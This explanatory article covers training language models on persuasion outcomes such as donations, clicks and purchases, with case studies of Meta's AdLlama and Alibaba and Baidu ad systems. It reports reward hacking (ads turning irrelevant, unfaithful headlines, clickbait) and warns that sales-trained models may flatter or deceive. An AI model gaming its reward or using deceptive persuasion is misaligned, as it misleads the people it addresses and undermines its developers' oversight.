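# Purchases, donations and opinion change as training rewards for persuasive AI

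## What does it mean to train an AI on persuasion outcomes?

Persuasion is influence that works through a person's own thinking and that the person can, in principle, resist. Advertisers, charities and political campaigns judge whether their persuasion worked by counting the clicks, purchases, sign-ups, donations or changed survey answers that follow. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write persuasive messages and hold persuasive conversations. Developers can use the same counts to train a model to be more persuasive, so that it learns from what its readers did next. How well this can work depends on how accurately a message can be judged by the purchase or donation that follows it.

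Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, trained a chatbot to ask for donations using 1,017 conversations in which one person had tried to persuade another to give to the charity Save the Children. The second person could give any part of a $2 payment and keep the rest. About 54 per cent gave something and the average gift was 35 cents, according to *Refine and Imitate* (2020), an earlier attempt at a chatbot for the same task. Hong and Lin's team scored each conversation by the gift that followed, so a dollar scored twice as high as fifty cents and a refusal scored zero.

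Training an AI on persuasion outcomes is reinforcement learning. The model produces attempts, each attempt gets a score, called the reward, and an algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. In the donation task the reward comes only at the end, so the algorithm has to work out which words led to it. It estimates V, the final gift expected from the conversation so far, and Q, the final gift expected if the chatbot's next word is a particular one. It then multiplies that word's original probability by e^(α(Q − V)), where α sets how strongly the estimates count, and rescales so the probabilities add up to one. Before rescaling, a word that doesn't change the expected gift keeps its original probability, while a word that raises it by ten cents becomes about 10 per cent more likely if α is 1 and gifts are in dollars.

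The chatbot learned only from stored results, which makes this offline training. In online training, a model sends out new messages and learns from the reactions, so somebody has to be there to react. Trainers can reduce the need for live reactions with a reward model, a second model that has learned from past results to predict the reward of a new attempt. The donation chatbot relied heavily on one. The human fundraisers in the original conversations were often not very effective, so the researchers had a language model pick out weak lines and suggest better ones, and another model play out the rest of the conversation. A language model then predicted the donation after seeing examples of real conversations and what they had raised. These simulated conversations, with their predicted donations, made up four fifths of the final training set.

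Fifteen people then talked with the trained chatbot and the other chatbots, again with real money that they could keep. The trained chatbot raised an average of $0.57 per conversation, compared with $0.51 for the best chatbot given only a written prompt. Donations to the trained chatbot had a standard deviation of $0.75, so with so few people the six-cent difference can't be distinguished from chance.

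Donations can also be used to measure a model's persuasiveness without training it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people received a £1 bonus after a chat and could give any part of it to Save the Children. People who had talked with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more on average than people who had chatted about something unrelated, compared with 6.6 pence more for people who had talked with professional canvassers paid £140 an hour. The researchers told the model which strategy to use and did not train it on the donations. However, the data is already in the form reinforcement learning needs, since each of the 1,528 conversations is paired with a donation between 0 and 100 pence that could serve as a reward.

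### Ratings and outcomes

An outcome reward comes from what people did or believed after a message, such as the gift, a purchase or a changed survey answer. A rating reward comes from people's judgement of the message itself, such as which of two replies they prefer. Hong and colleagues' fifteen users also rated how natural each chatbot sounded from 1 to 5, and those scores would have been a rating reward if they had been used in training.

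Human ratings have played a large part in turning language models into usable assistants. Developers ask people to compare replies, fit a reward model to their choices, and train the assistant against its predictions. In a 2024 comment reproduced by Simon Willison, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy said this training cannot run for long because the assistant soon finds replies that score well with the reward model without being good. He thought an objective reward would be better but hard to find for open-ended tasks such as summarising an article or telling a joke. For persuasion, a sale seems to offer such a reward because it records what a person did, not their opinion of a message. High ratings for a message don't establish that people will buy after reading it.

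### Why mathematics and code came first

Some tasks did have objective rewards. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem against an answer key, or run code against tests. A score that comes from an objective check rather than somebody's judgement is called a verifiable reward. At the end of 2025, Raschka's *The State Of LLMs 2025* still described training on verifiable rewards as mainly used for mathematics and code.

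Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, observes that some tasks are far easier to check than to do. A sudoku may take an hour to solve and a few seconds to check. People can also make checking easier by doing some work beforehand, such as writing an answer key or software tests. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. Wei names five properties that make a task verifiable: everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked rather than just passed or failed. When all five hold, training can take many small steps with a lot of information in each.

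Karpathy came to much the same view in *Verifiability* (2025) by asking whether an AI can practise a task. Practice needs an environment that is resettable (the model can start again), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process scores each attempt). Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* argues that verifiable rewards improved that year's models so much partly because objective rewards are not "gameable", which let developers train against them for much longer than against ratings.

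The evidence for the law is weaker than its wording suggests. Wei points out that AI has solved most of the field's benchmarks and that most of them are easy to check, but also that a hard-to-check benchmark would be unlikely to become popular, so the solved benchmarks were always going to be checkable tasks. The laboratories' choices also matter. In a 2026 talk quoted in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy said that models excel at whatever the laboratories chose to put into reinforcement learning and struggle elsewhere. A shortage of models trained on sales would therefore be weak evidence that sales make a poor reward, since the laboratories may have been focused on code.

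Still, the two accounts agree on most of what a good reward requires, and together they give a list of six requirements.

| Requirement | Meaning | Tests for a piece of code |
|---|---|---|
| True | A high score means the attempt really was good | Yes, if the tests cover enough cases |
| Fast | The score arrives soon after the attempt | Usually within seconds |
| Cheap | Trainers can afford to score a very large number of attempts | Yes; many tests run at once |
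| Low in noise | Equally good attempts get equal scores | Yes; the same program normally gets the same result |
| Repeatable on the same case | The model can try again from exactly the same starting point | Yes; the problem does not change between attempts |
| Hard to game | The model cannot raise its score without getting better at the task | Mostly; thin tests leave loopholes |

Persuasion outcomes easily provide Wei's fifth property, a graded score, so it is left out here. A donation is an amount, and although a purchase either happens or doesn't, the share of people who buy can serve as a score. Wei suggests the same averaging for pass-or-fail tasks. The section on noise and price covers how many people this averaging requires.

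Neither Wei nor Karpathy was writing about persuasion, but each gives an example that comes close. Wei's example of a claim that is easy to make and very hard to check concerns a diet of only bison and broccoli, because finding out whether it benefits a whole population would take years. An advertisement is hard to check for the same reason, since its effects are on people, who differ from one another and change for many other reasons. Karpathy's example is easier to check. He lists "amount of time spent watching videos" alongside mathematics and code among the tasks on which AI may pass the best experts, and a video service can record this automatically for every viewer. The task meets Karpathy's three conditions, but it meets the first only loosely, because the service can start again with another viewer or on another evening but never with the same viewer in the same state of mind. Unlike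 a mathematics problem, a person being persuaded remembers the last attempt.

### Barnes's argument

Well before either essay, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes argued in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) that machine learning is unusually well suited to persuasion because attempts are short and feedback is plentiful. A persuasive conversation lasts minutes or hours. Advertisers already collect reactions in bulk through A/B tests, which show different versions to random groups, and a developer without customers can pay people to chat with the model and then report their opinions. Barnes calculated that at $20 an hour, $100 million buys five million hours, or 30 million ten-minute chats. The chats in Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment lasted ten minutes at the median. Their four experiments, a large academic project, included 18,978 conversations in total, so Barnes's budget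 would buy more than a thousand times as many.

Barnes also considered delayed rewards, such as one based on what the person believes several days after the chat. Waiting for the result is slow, but the model takes no actions in the meantime, so the algorithm only has to spread credit over a few messages from one chat. Learning from this reward is therefore much easier than learning to act in the world over a long period. An AI that runs a company for a year, for example, makes thousands of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Barnes adds that a model can begin by imitating skilled human persuaders, and that the attitude a person expresses during the chat gives an early hint of the final result.

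Developers can also end up with a persuasive model without intending to. Barnes warned that training on naive customer feedback tends to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasive AI, Jones and Bergen (2024) expected that training on click-through rates (the share of viewers who click), users' sentiment and their agreement in conversation could quickly make a model more persuasive. They also allowed that the gain might be negligible, since whole industries have spent generations refining persuasion.

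Barnes had several reasons to doubt the prospect of highly persuasive AI. Humans evolved among others who tried to manipulate them, so there should be few easy ways for an untrusted stranger to change what somebody does in an important matter in one short contact. The evidence in 2021 fitted this. Political canvassing seemed to have small effects if any, studies of propaganda mostly found shifts of one or two percentage points in vote share, and only about 5 per cent of Americans changed their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. Persuasion is also hard to measure, because what people say they believe straight after a chat is not always what they believe, and it is harder to collect data on lasting changes that show up in their actions. Barnes put the chance of highly persuasive AI arriving at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning at 15 per cent, and called the figure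 very made-up.

Later evidence clearly shows that one short contact can shift stated opinions more easily than Barnes had reason to think. In the first two experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, a text conversation with an AI, typically lasting about 15 minutes, moved people's agreement with a policy by 13.9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat on a neutral subject. The evidence does less to weaken Barnes's doubt about important actions. The donors in the fourth experiment were survey participants giving away part of a one-pound bonus, and when the researchers offered them a new donation decision about four and a half months later, they could detect no effect of the earlier chat. AI persuasion may instead influence important decisions through long acquaintance with a companion or assistant that people consult every day, which Barnes thought twice as likely. Training for that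 would lack the short attempts that made persuasion look easy to learn.

### What a purchase confirms

A proof checker, which goes through a mathematical proof step by step, can confirm that a theorem holds, but a purchase confirms only that a sale happened. The customer may have planned to buy anyway, which is why careful advertisers compare buyers with similar people who saw no message. The customer may also return the goods, or the message may have worked by means that neither the customer nor an honest seller would approve of. Jones and Bergen distinguish rational persuasion, which uses open argument, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide, but both can lead to the same sale and so the same reward. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of opinion change, so rewarding opinion change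 alone would do little to train a model to favor accurate claims.

Outcome rewards only partly meet the first requirement. They record events about as accurately as any reward can, and more accurately than ratings do, but they reflect a message's quality only on average, over enough people and against the right comparison. The question is whether purchases, donations and measured opinions contain enough information about the quality of individual messages to improve a model through reinforcement learning, and how many people and how much money and time this would take.

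Researchers who have worked with real donations have tended to move away from them. Hong and colleagues described the donation as an "inherently very noisy" reward and tested their chatbot on simulated donors as well as the fifteen real ones. About six months later, *Planning without Search* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2025) applied a new method to the same $2 task, with a language model playing every donor.

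## How do advertisers and campaigns already learn from outcomes?

Companies and campaigns have for years based everyday decisions on outcomes like real donations, which researchers training donation chatbots found too noisy to rely on. Their basic tool is the A/B test. Someone writes two or more versions of a message, and software randomly assigns each person who arrives to one of them. The software then compares the rates at which each group clicks, buys or signs up, and the sender shows the best-performing version to everyone else. Random assignment makes the comparison fair because, on average, the groups differ only in the version they saw.

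In December 2007, Barack Obama's first presidential campaign tested which version of a web page led the most visitors to leave an email address, so that it could later ask them for money and volunteer work. Dan Siroker, then the campaign's director of analytics, described the test in *Obama's $60 million dollar experiment* (2010). His team combined four buttons with six images or videos, which gave 24 versions, and showed each of 310,382 visitors one version at random. About 13,000 people saw each. On the original page, 8.26 per cent of visitors signed up, compared with 11.6 per cent on the best version, which had a family picture and a "Learn More" button. That gap is about nine times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), so luck can't explain it. The campaign staff had favoured one of the videos, but every video did worse than every image.

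The $60 million in the title is much less certain, because the experiment measured sign-ups and the donations are extrapolated from them. About 10 million people signed up through the page during the campaign. Siroker calculated that the old page would have signed up 7.12 million, and multiplied the extra 2.88 million by $21, the average donation per email address. The estimate depends on the new page keeping its advantage for the rest of the campaign, and on people who signed up only because of the better page giving as much as everyone else. The second assumption is doubtful, since the keenest supporters would probably have signed up anyway. Siroker also had testing software to sell by 2010. *How A/B Testing Helped Win the White House—Twice*, a later book chapter, gives the figure as $57 million.

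### Shifting traffic during the test

An equal split loses some sign-ups. In the Obama test, 23 of every 24 visitors saw a page other than the eventual winner, and some of them would have signed up if they had seen the winner. A bandit algorithm reduces this loss by sending more people to the version that is doing better while the test is still running. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, because the problem is like that of a gambler who has to find out which of several machines pays best while paying for every pull.

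One common method is Thompson sampling. Suppose 80 of the 1,000 people who saw version A signed up, and 100 of the 1,000 who saw version B did. B looks better, but there is still roughly a 6 per cent chance that A is better. For each new visitor, the algorithm randomly draws a plausible sign-up rate for each version, based on the results so far, and shows the version with the higher drawn rate. About 94 per cent of new visitors therefore see B. The rest see A, in case its lower sign-up rate was bad luck, and A's share grows again if many of them sign up.

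Because the algorithm shows the losing version to few people, it gives only a rough estimate of how much worse that version is. If eager supporters arrive on the day after a televised debate, they mostly see whichever version is ahead that day and make it look better than it is. Delayed outcomes are also a problem, because the algorithm has to assign today's visitors to a version before yesterday's have donated.

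A bandit is the simplest form of reinforcement learning. When a bandit chooses messages, each choice is an attempt and the reader's response is the reward.

### What testing is worth to a campaign

Campaigns usually keep their test results private. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) uses the complete archive of experiments that Swayable, an ad-testing company, ran on candidate videos for Democratic and left-leaning clients in 2018 and 2020. The archive holds 146 experiments on 617 ads from 51 campaigns, with about half a million respondents. Swayable recruited people online, showed each of them either a campaign's ad or an unrelated public service video, and then asked how likely they were to vote for the candidate. Campaigns could not hold back disappointing results, so the averages are more trustworthy than those from published experiments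 alone.

The average ad moved stated vote choice by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale in 2018, by 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidential level, and by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. The value of testing depends more on how much ads differ than on their average effect. Each ad had only a few hundred viewers, so measured effects would differ even if all the ads were equally good. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* estimates how much variation chance alone would produce and treats the remainder as real. The real effects had standard deviations of 1.4, 0.5 and 0.3 points in the three sets of races. (The first figure is from the paper's errata; the original text has 1.5.) That is about half the average effect, so if ads follow a bell curve, roughly one in six is at least 50 per cent more persuasive than the average ad. The standard deviation for the lower 2020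 races is the least certain of the three, and its margin of error reaches zero.

A campaign could save the cost of testing if it knew in advance what makes an ad persuasive. Research assistants coded the ads for about 30 features that scholars or campaign professionals consider important, such as a negative tone, an appeal to anger, new facts, or an ordinary person as the speaker. Hewitt and colleagues then checked whether each feature was associated with larger effects in all three sets of races. Only one of the 39 checks gave a consistent result. Pushier ads improved opinions of the candidate more in both sets of 2020 races, though they didn't reliably have a larger effect on vote choice. Some features predicted success in 2018 but not in 2020.

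Professional judgement is no substitute either. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, measured the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues in a large survey experiment, then asked 1,524 practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict those effects. The practitioners worked for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organisations (Yale University, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, 2024). Both groups did barely better than chance. The public overestimated the messages' effects, and once the researchers allowed for this, the practitioners had no meaningful advantage. Neither long experience nor expertise in the issue improved their predictions.

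If experienced campaigners can barely tell which message will persuade, rewarding a model based on their ratings rather than on outcomes would teach it very little about persuasion.

Experts' forecasts look slightly better outside politics. *Academics are more specific and practitioners more sensitive* compared forecasts about which interventions would work and found that practitioners were better at identifying the best performers and academics at identifying the worst. But *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) compared professionals' forecasts with very crude rules, such as predicting that none of 53 schemes to get gym members to exercise more would have any effect, and found that the professionals did no better. Experts may help choose which interventions to test, but the tests are still necessary.

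Hewitt and colleagues estimated the value of ad testing by simulating a typical US Senate campaign. They assumed that ordinary television advertising wins one net vote per $200, that an ad costs $15,000 to make, and that a survey respondent costs $2.50. The simulated campaign chose how many ads to make and how many people to test them on, then spent the rest of its budget airing the ad that scored best. The most productive plans spent 10 to 13 per cent of the media budget on testing. For a campaign with $5 million, testing added 15,197 votes to the 25,000 it would have won otherwise, so each vote cost about $124. A campaign with $1 million gained 1,581 votes on top of 5,000, at about $152 each. Larger campaigns gain more because they can afford more ads and respondents and show the winning ad to more people. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that experiments increase the influence of money in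 elections.

The simulation assumes that an ad that is 50 per cent better than average in a survey is also 50 per cent better on television. Hewitt and colleagues know of no test of this assumption. Survey respondents watch the whole ad and answer straight away, and the researchers estimate that an ad's effect in a survey is about a hundred times its effect in the field. They correct for this only on average. If the assumption holds, survey answers could serve as a training reward even though they greatly overstate the effects, because better ads would still score higher. If some ads work well only in surveys, a campaign would pick the wrong ads, and a model trained on the scores would learn to write ads that work on survey respondents.

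### Choosing a message and changing the writer

Testing, whether with an equal split or a bandit, selects among finished messages and doesn't change the writer. A bandit makes the better ad more likely to appear, but whoever wrote it is no more likely to write another good one. Training instead uses the outcome to change the writer. The donation chatbot's training affected every later conversation, including those with people unlike anyone in the data.

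Picking the best of many ads also has diminishing returns. Suppose the true effects of ads follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half the average, as Hewitt and colleagues estimated, and the test always finds the best one. The best of 10 ads will then typically be about 1.8 times as effective as the average ad, the best of 100 about 2.3 times, and the best of 1,000 about 2.7 times. Each step needs ten times as many ads and at least ten times as many respondents, for a smaller improvement. Language models make writing the ads almost free but don't reduce the cost of respondents. A model trained to write more effective ads could raise the average of the whole batch, and the campaign could still test the batch and pick the best.

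Learning by reading the results falls between the two. Campaign staff do this when they conclude that images work better than videos, and a language model can do it if someone puts last week's results in its prompt and asks for new versions. OpenAI's *Ads* developer page describes an interface that lets software upload advertisements to ChatGPT and query how they performed, so a program could write ads, run them, read the results and write new ones without any staff. The model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it writes, don't change, so the model has to read the results again each time and can use only as many as fit in its prompt.

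Whether training would do better depends on how well lessons from old ads apply to new ones. In the archive, lessons from 2018 mostly did not hold in 2020, which is some reason for doubt. But the archive's features were broad categories chosen by people. A model trained on the full text of the ads could find patterns that nobody thought to code, though it would have to find them in the same noisy results. Commercial advertisers have an easier task than campaigns because they can collect new outcomes every day for the same product. Meta has already trained a model that writes ads.

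### Who holds the outcomes

Training needs messages paired with their outcomes, but different organisations often hold the two kinds of data. A shop knows who bought and who returned the goods, and a charity knows who gave and who gave again, but neither sees most of the messages that reached the person elsewhere. Advertising platforms such as Google and Meta know who saw and clicked each ad, but they usually learn of a purchase only if the shop reports it. Their systems also decide who sees each ad, so two versions can reach different kinds of people. Campaign-testing firms such as Swayable assign messages at random and record the outcomes, but those outcomes are survey answers instead of votes.

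OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 with no way of measuring purchases, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT Ads gains view-through conversions with a fixed 1-day window* (2026). In May, OpenAI introduced tools that let businesses report purchases, leads and sign-ups back to it, according to its *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026). A shop places a small program, called a pixel, on its website. When somebody clicks an ad in ChatGPT, the address of the shop's page carries an identifier, which the pixel stores in the browser and sends back to OpenAI with any later purchase. Credited purchases take one or two days to appear in the advertiser's reports. By the end of August, campaigns that paid by the click or aimed at outcomes made up the majority, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The number of advertisers passed 100,000 in the autumn, according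 to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

So far, these outcomes are used to train systems that choose ads. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says the system picks ads by their expected relevance and outcomes, based on the current conversation and, if the user allows it, information from their other use of ChatGPT. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) adds that a language model interprets the chat and nominates candidate ads, separately from the system that writes the answers. OpenAI states that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers cannot see private conversations. Advertisers receive only totals, but OpenAI can hold the conversation, the ad and the reported purchase together, which puts it in an unusual position.

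Since August, OpenAI has shown some advertisers how many people bought within a day of seeing a ChatGPT ad without clicking it. PPC Land found that OpenAI's automatic bidding ignores these purchases and learns only from those that followed a click. If someone reads an ad without clicking it and buys from the shop's website the next morning, the bidding system doesn't count the sale as a success. Some of the totals OpenAI reports may also include purchases that it can't match to an ad directly and instead credits by statistical estimate.

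OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* (2026) announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let people who click an ad talk to an AI agent sponsored by the business. A chat followed by a reported purchase has the same form as the donation data, and there could be far more of these chats. OpenAI has not said that it trains agents on such purchases.

Meta collects outcomes on a larger scale and is moving in a similar direction. In October 2025 it announced that it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to personalise the content and ads they see, except on sensitive subjects such as religion, health and politics. It also offers advertisers tools that automatically generate and vary their ads. Meta therefore has the person's stated interests, the generated message and, where the advertiser reports it, the sale.

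### Legal and policy limits

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if those techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. According to the Act's preamble, ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself manipulation of this kind, so a company can train an AI ad writer on sales in Europe, provided the system doesn't break this rule. The preamble also states that a company can break the rule without intending harm. This matters for outcome rewards because a model trained on sales may learn to make deceptive claims that sell well, even if nobody asked for deception.

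Consent is a looser constraint. Companies routinely run A/B tests on their customers without asking, and US federal rules on research with human subjects mostly bind institutions that receive federal money. Those rules may also not cover academics who analyse stored results. Hewitt and colleagues, who received data with identities removed, stated that their research did not involve human subjects. Experiments on unsuspecting people can still provoke a strong reaction. In 2025 it emerged that University of Zurich researchers had posted AI-written arguments on a Reddit debating forum for several months, without telling its members, to test whether the arguments changed minds. The forum's moderators objected publicly, and the researchers decided not to publish.

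Privacy law restricts the collection of outcome data. By default, OpenAI's pixel treats visitors as having consented to tracking, PPC Land reported. In countries where the law requires consent first, the website has to change that setting, and the pixel then doesn't record purchases by visitors who refuse. The buyers it does record may not be typical of all buyers. OpenAI also shows no ads to people on its Plus, Pro and Business plans or to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s, which further narrows the data.

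OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibited using its services for political campaigning or lobbying. Anthropic loosened its rules in September 2025 to permit more ordinary political content, but still prohibited deceptive uses and the targeting of voters. Both sets of rules apply to models used through the companies' own services. A campaign with its own test results could instead download a model with public parameters and use those results to train it on its own computers, where no developer would see what it was doing.

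## Have language models been trained on clicks and purchases?

Meta, Alibaba and Baidu have all trained language models to write advertising or headlines using records of what people clicked, and live tests of these models found modest gains. Training on purchases has mostly used another model's predictions of them. Meta's system is the best documented.

### How Meta trained AdLlama

Meta's Text Generation feature offers Facebook advertisers several rewrites of their ad text. Advertisers can pick, edit or ignore the suggestions, and can run up to five versions at once. The first model behind the feature launched in November 2023. It was based on Llama 2 Chat, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, which Meta trained to imitate a curated set of rewritten ads, without using clicks as a training signal.

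*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, AdLlama. The data came from an older Meta tool that let advertisers submit several texts of their own for one ad, with the same image, title and intended audience. Jiang and colleagues kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times, paired texts from the same ad, and labelled the one with the higher click-through rate as preferred. This gave them about 7 million pairs.

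From these pairs they trained a reward model, which gives each text a score, r. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the recorded winners as well as possible, on the assumption that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Under the Bradley–Terry model, two texts with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of winning, and a text one point ahead has a 73 per cent chance. Developers use the model in the same way to learn from human ratings.

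Jiang and colleagues also tried training a reward model to predict each text's click-through rate directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts. Click rates differ greatly between property ads and restaurant ads, for example, so a model can predict them fairly well just by recognising the type of business. Within a pair, the business and the picture are the same, so wording is the main explanation for the difference in click rates, though the two texts may also have reached different kinds of people.

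On pairs it had not seen, the reward model picked the winner about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Some of its errors come from noise in the click counts. A text with 2,000 views and a 3 per cent click-through rate gets about 60 clicks, and chance alone commonly changes that number by about eight. Some recorded winners were therefore the worse text, and no model could have reliably predicted them.

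Jiang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to change the ad writer so that the average of the following quantity became as large as possible:

r(x, y) − β · KL(new model, original model) − α · length(y)

Here x is the advertiser's text and y is the rewrite. The first term is the reward model's score for the rewrite. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's next-word probabilities have moved from the starting model's. Subtracting it keeps the writing close to ordinary ad copy, the only kind of text the reward model was trained to score. The third term penalizes length, because the model otherwise tended to write longer and longer ads. The constants β and α set the weights of the two penalties.

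### Over-exploiting the reward model

Even with the penalties, the ads became irrelevant or repetitive after a certain number of training steps, although the algorithm reliably raised the reward model's score. The ad-writing model had begun to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which is known as overoptimisation or reward hacking. Jiang and colleagues dealt with this by monitoring the training with a second reward model, trained on different data, and having people compare a small number of texts, then choosing which saved version of the ad-writing model to use. Human ratings therefore helped to decide which version advertisers received, even though the reward came from clicks.

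In a Baidu experiment reported in *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write headlines for a news and video feed with about 100 million daily users. Their reward model had learned from 8 million pairs of headlines with different click-through rates, and the full reward also included checks that the headline was faithful to the content and that the suggestions differed from one another. When they removed the faithfulness check, the predicted click score rose from 11.38 to 12.79, while a separate measure of whether the content supported the headline fell from 80 to 47. They did not show those headlines to the public, so the experiment did not test whether readers would have clicked on them more.

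Exploitation can also happen without a reward model. *From What Works to Why It Works* describes a model fine-tuned on 23,437 headlines from A/B tests. The share of its headlines containing the word "shocking" rose from 0.7 per cent before this training to 43.7 per cent afterwards. The word may well have helped some tested headlines, but the tests could not have measured how readers respond when nearly half of all headlines use it. Adding explanations of why headlines work, such as the curiosity they arouse, reduced the clickbait. Human evaluators preferred the resulting headlines 38 per cent of the time, compared with 31.5 per cent for those from standard fine-tuning.

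Training on new outcomes could correct such mistakes. If a reward model overrates a word, the language model starts using it often, readers don't click, and the next round of training lowers the word's score. AdLlama was trained in only a single offline pass over past results of human-written ads. Jiang and colleagues suggest improving it by learning from clicks on its own ads.

### AdLlama against the imitation model

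Meta tested AdLlama from 16 February to 25 April 2024 on 34,849 advertisers in the United States, who created about 640,000 ad variations. It randomly gave 17,217 of them AdLlama and the other 17,632 an improved version of the imitation model. Advertisers with AdLlama had click-through rates 6.7 per cent higher, roughly 3.3 per cent of views compared with 3.1 per cent (p = 0.03).

The 6.7 per cent estimate has a plausible range of about 1 to 13 per cent, based on its standard error. It is adjusted for advertisers' earlier click rates, industry, budget and other characteristics. Without the adjustment, the two rates were 3.04 and 3.44 per cent, a relative gap of 13 per cent. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly clear, but its size is uncertain.

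Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 per cent more variations, 19.9 on average instead of 16.8, although they made no more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions better. Some of the extra clicks may also have come from the larger number of variations rather than from better writing, because Meta's delivery system favours the versions that perform best and had more to choose from.

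Baidu's headline test did separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of choosing among its headlines. Compared with the original headlines, single headlines from an imitation-trained model reduced clicks by 1.5 per cent. When a bandit algorithm chose among several of that model's headlines, clicks rose by 1.37 per cent. With the reinforcement-trained model and the same kind of bandit, clicks rose by 2.28 per cent, or by 2.57 per cent when the selector also used information about each reader. Choosing among headlines therefore added nearly three percentage points, and changing the model added about one.

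The test compared AdLlama with a model trained to imitate ads, not with one trained on people's ratings of ads. The result supports training on clicks over copying examples, but it doesn't establish that clicks make a better reward than ratings. The test also measured only clicks, which Jiang and colleagues acknowledge are a proxy for the real goal, the conversion rate (purchases or other conversions per view). They call the conversion rate "a far noisier metric" because conversions are so sparse, and they don't report whether AdLlama's ads sold more.

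### Learning directly from click tests

Alibaba's shopping platform used clicks to train CTOP, a system that writes product titles for display ads (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025, *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*). The researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on pairs of texts, without a separate reward model. DPO makes the winning text in each pair more probable and the losing text less probable, each relative to the model's starting point. They chose it because click results arrive late and are too noisy to train a good click predictor.

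Noise was still a serious problem. Their first model, trained on 50,000 pairs from live tests, beat the merchants' own titles on only 42.1 per cent of products. To find out why, they trained three models, one each on pairs from products with few, a moderate number and many views, and tested each on reliable pairs it had not seen. The model trained on products with at most 100 views picked the winner 52.3 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. The model trained on products with more than 500 views reached 57.6 per cent, about the same as AdLlama's reward model.

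For the second attempt, Chen and colleagues generated five titles for each of 200,000 products, with each title in the style of a different successful ad. They tested these against the merchants' titles for two weeks on 5 per cent of the platform's traffic. A second group with identical settings received the same titles at the same time. The researchers paired each generated title that got a higher click-through rate than the merchant's with the merchant's title, which gave 500,000 training pairs.

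Each pair's weight in training started as the size of the win, divided by the largest win for the same product and multiplied by 2.5. If three generated titles beat the merchant's by 0.2, 0.5 and 1 percentage points, their weights would start at 0.5, 1.25 and 2.5. The weight was then halved if the title didn't also win in the duplicate group. This is a simple way to find lucky winners, since a title that won by chance has only about an even chance of winning again.

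They then ran another two-week test on a million new products to compare several ways of using the earlier results. A model with only a written prompt got 9.83 per cent fewer clicks than the merchants' titles. Training a model to imitate the best title for each product raised clicks by 0.92 per cent, plain DPO by 3.48 per cent and the weighted version by 4.76 per cent. All three trained models used the same data, so the differences come from the training method. Much of the gain comes from learning from the losing titles as well as the winners, and discounting unreliable pairs helps further.

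The titles have run on all of the platform's traffic since late 2024, and clicks have been 1.11 per cent higher than with human-written titles, about a quarter of the gain in the test. Revenue per thousand views has risen by 1.02 per cent, nearly as much as clicks, so the platform may simply be selling more clicks to advertisers. Chen and colleagues report no effect on purchases.

Angelopoulos, Lee and Misra had earlier tuned a language model on A/B tests of marketing emails in *Causal Alignment* (2024). The tuned model's subject lines got more clicks than human-written ones, according to *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (2025). The 2025 paper considers firms that have click records but can't run experiments. A news site, for example, may change its headline style at the same time as its readers' interests change. Training on the raw records would reward the new style for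 clicks that came from the change in interests. The paper proposes a way to correct for this during fine-tuning. Meta's and Alibaba's pairs largely avoid the problem because they compare texts for the same ad or product.

### Training on predicted purchases

Baidu went one step closer to sales with *RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes ads shown beside search results. Its main reward is the predicted share of views that end in both a click and a conversion. A second network makes this prediction from the search and the ad's details and text. It uses shared layers to predict clicks and conversions, so the plentiful clicks can help it learn about the much rarer conversions.

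RELATE also rewards quality and diversity. The quality rewards cover length, format, relevance to the search, factual correctness and avoidance of exaggerated or otherwise risky claims. The diversity reward subtracts points for phrases of two to ten words that the model uses too often.

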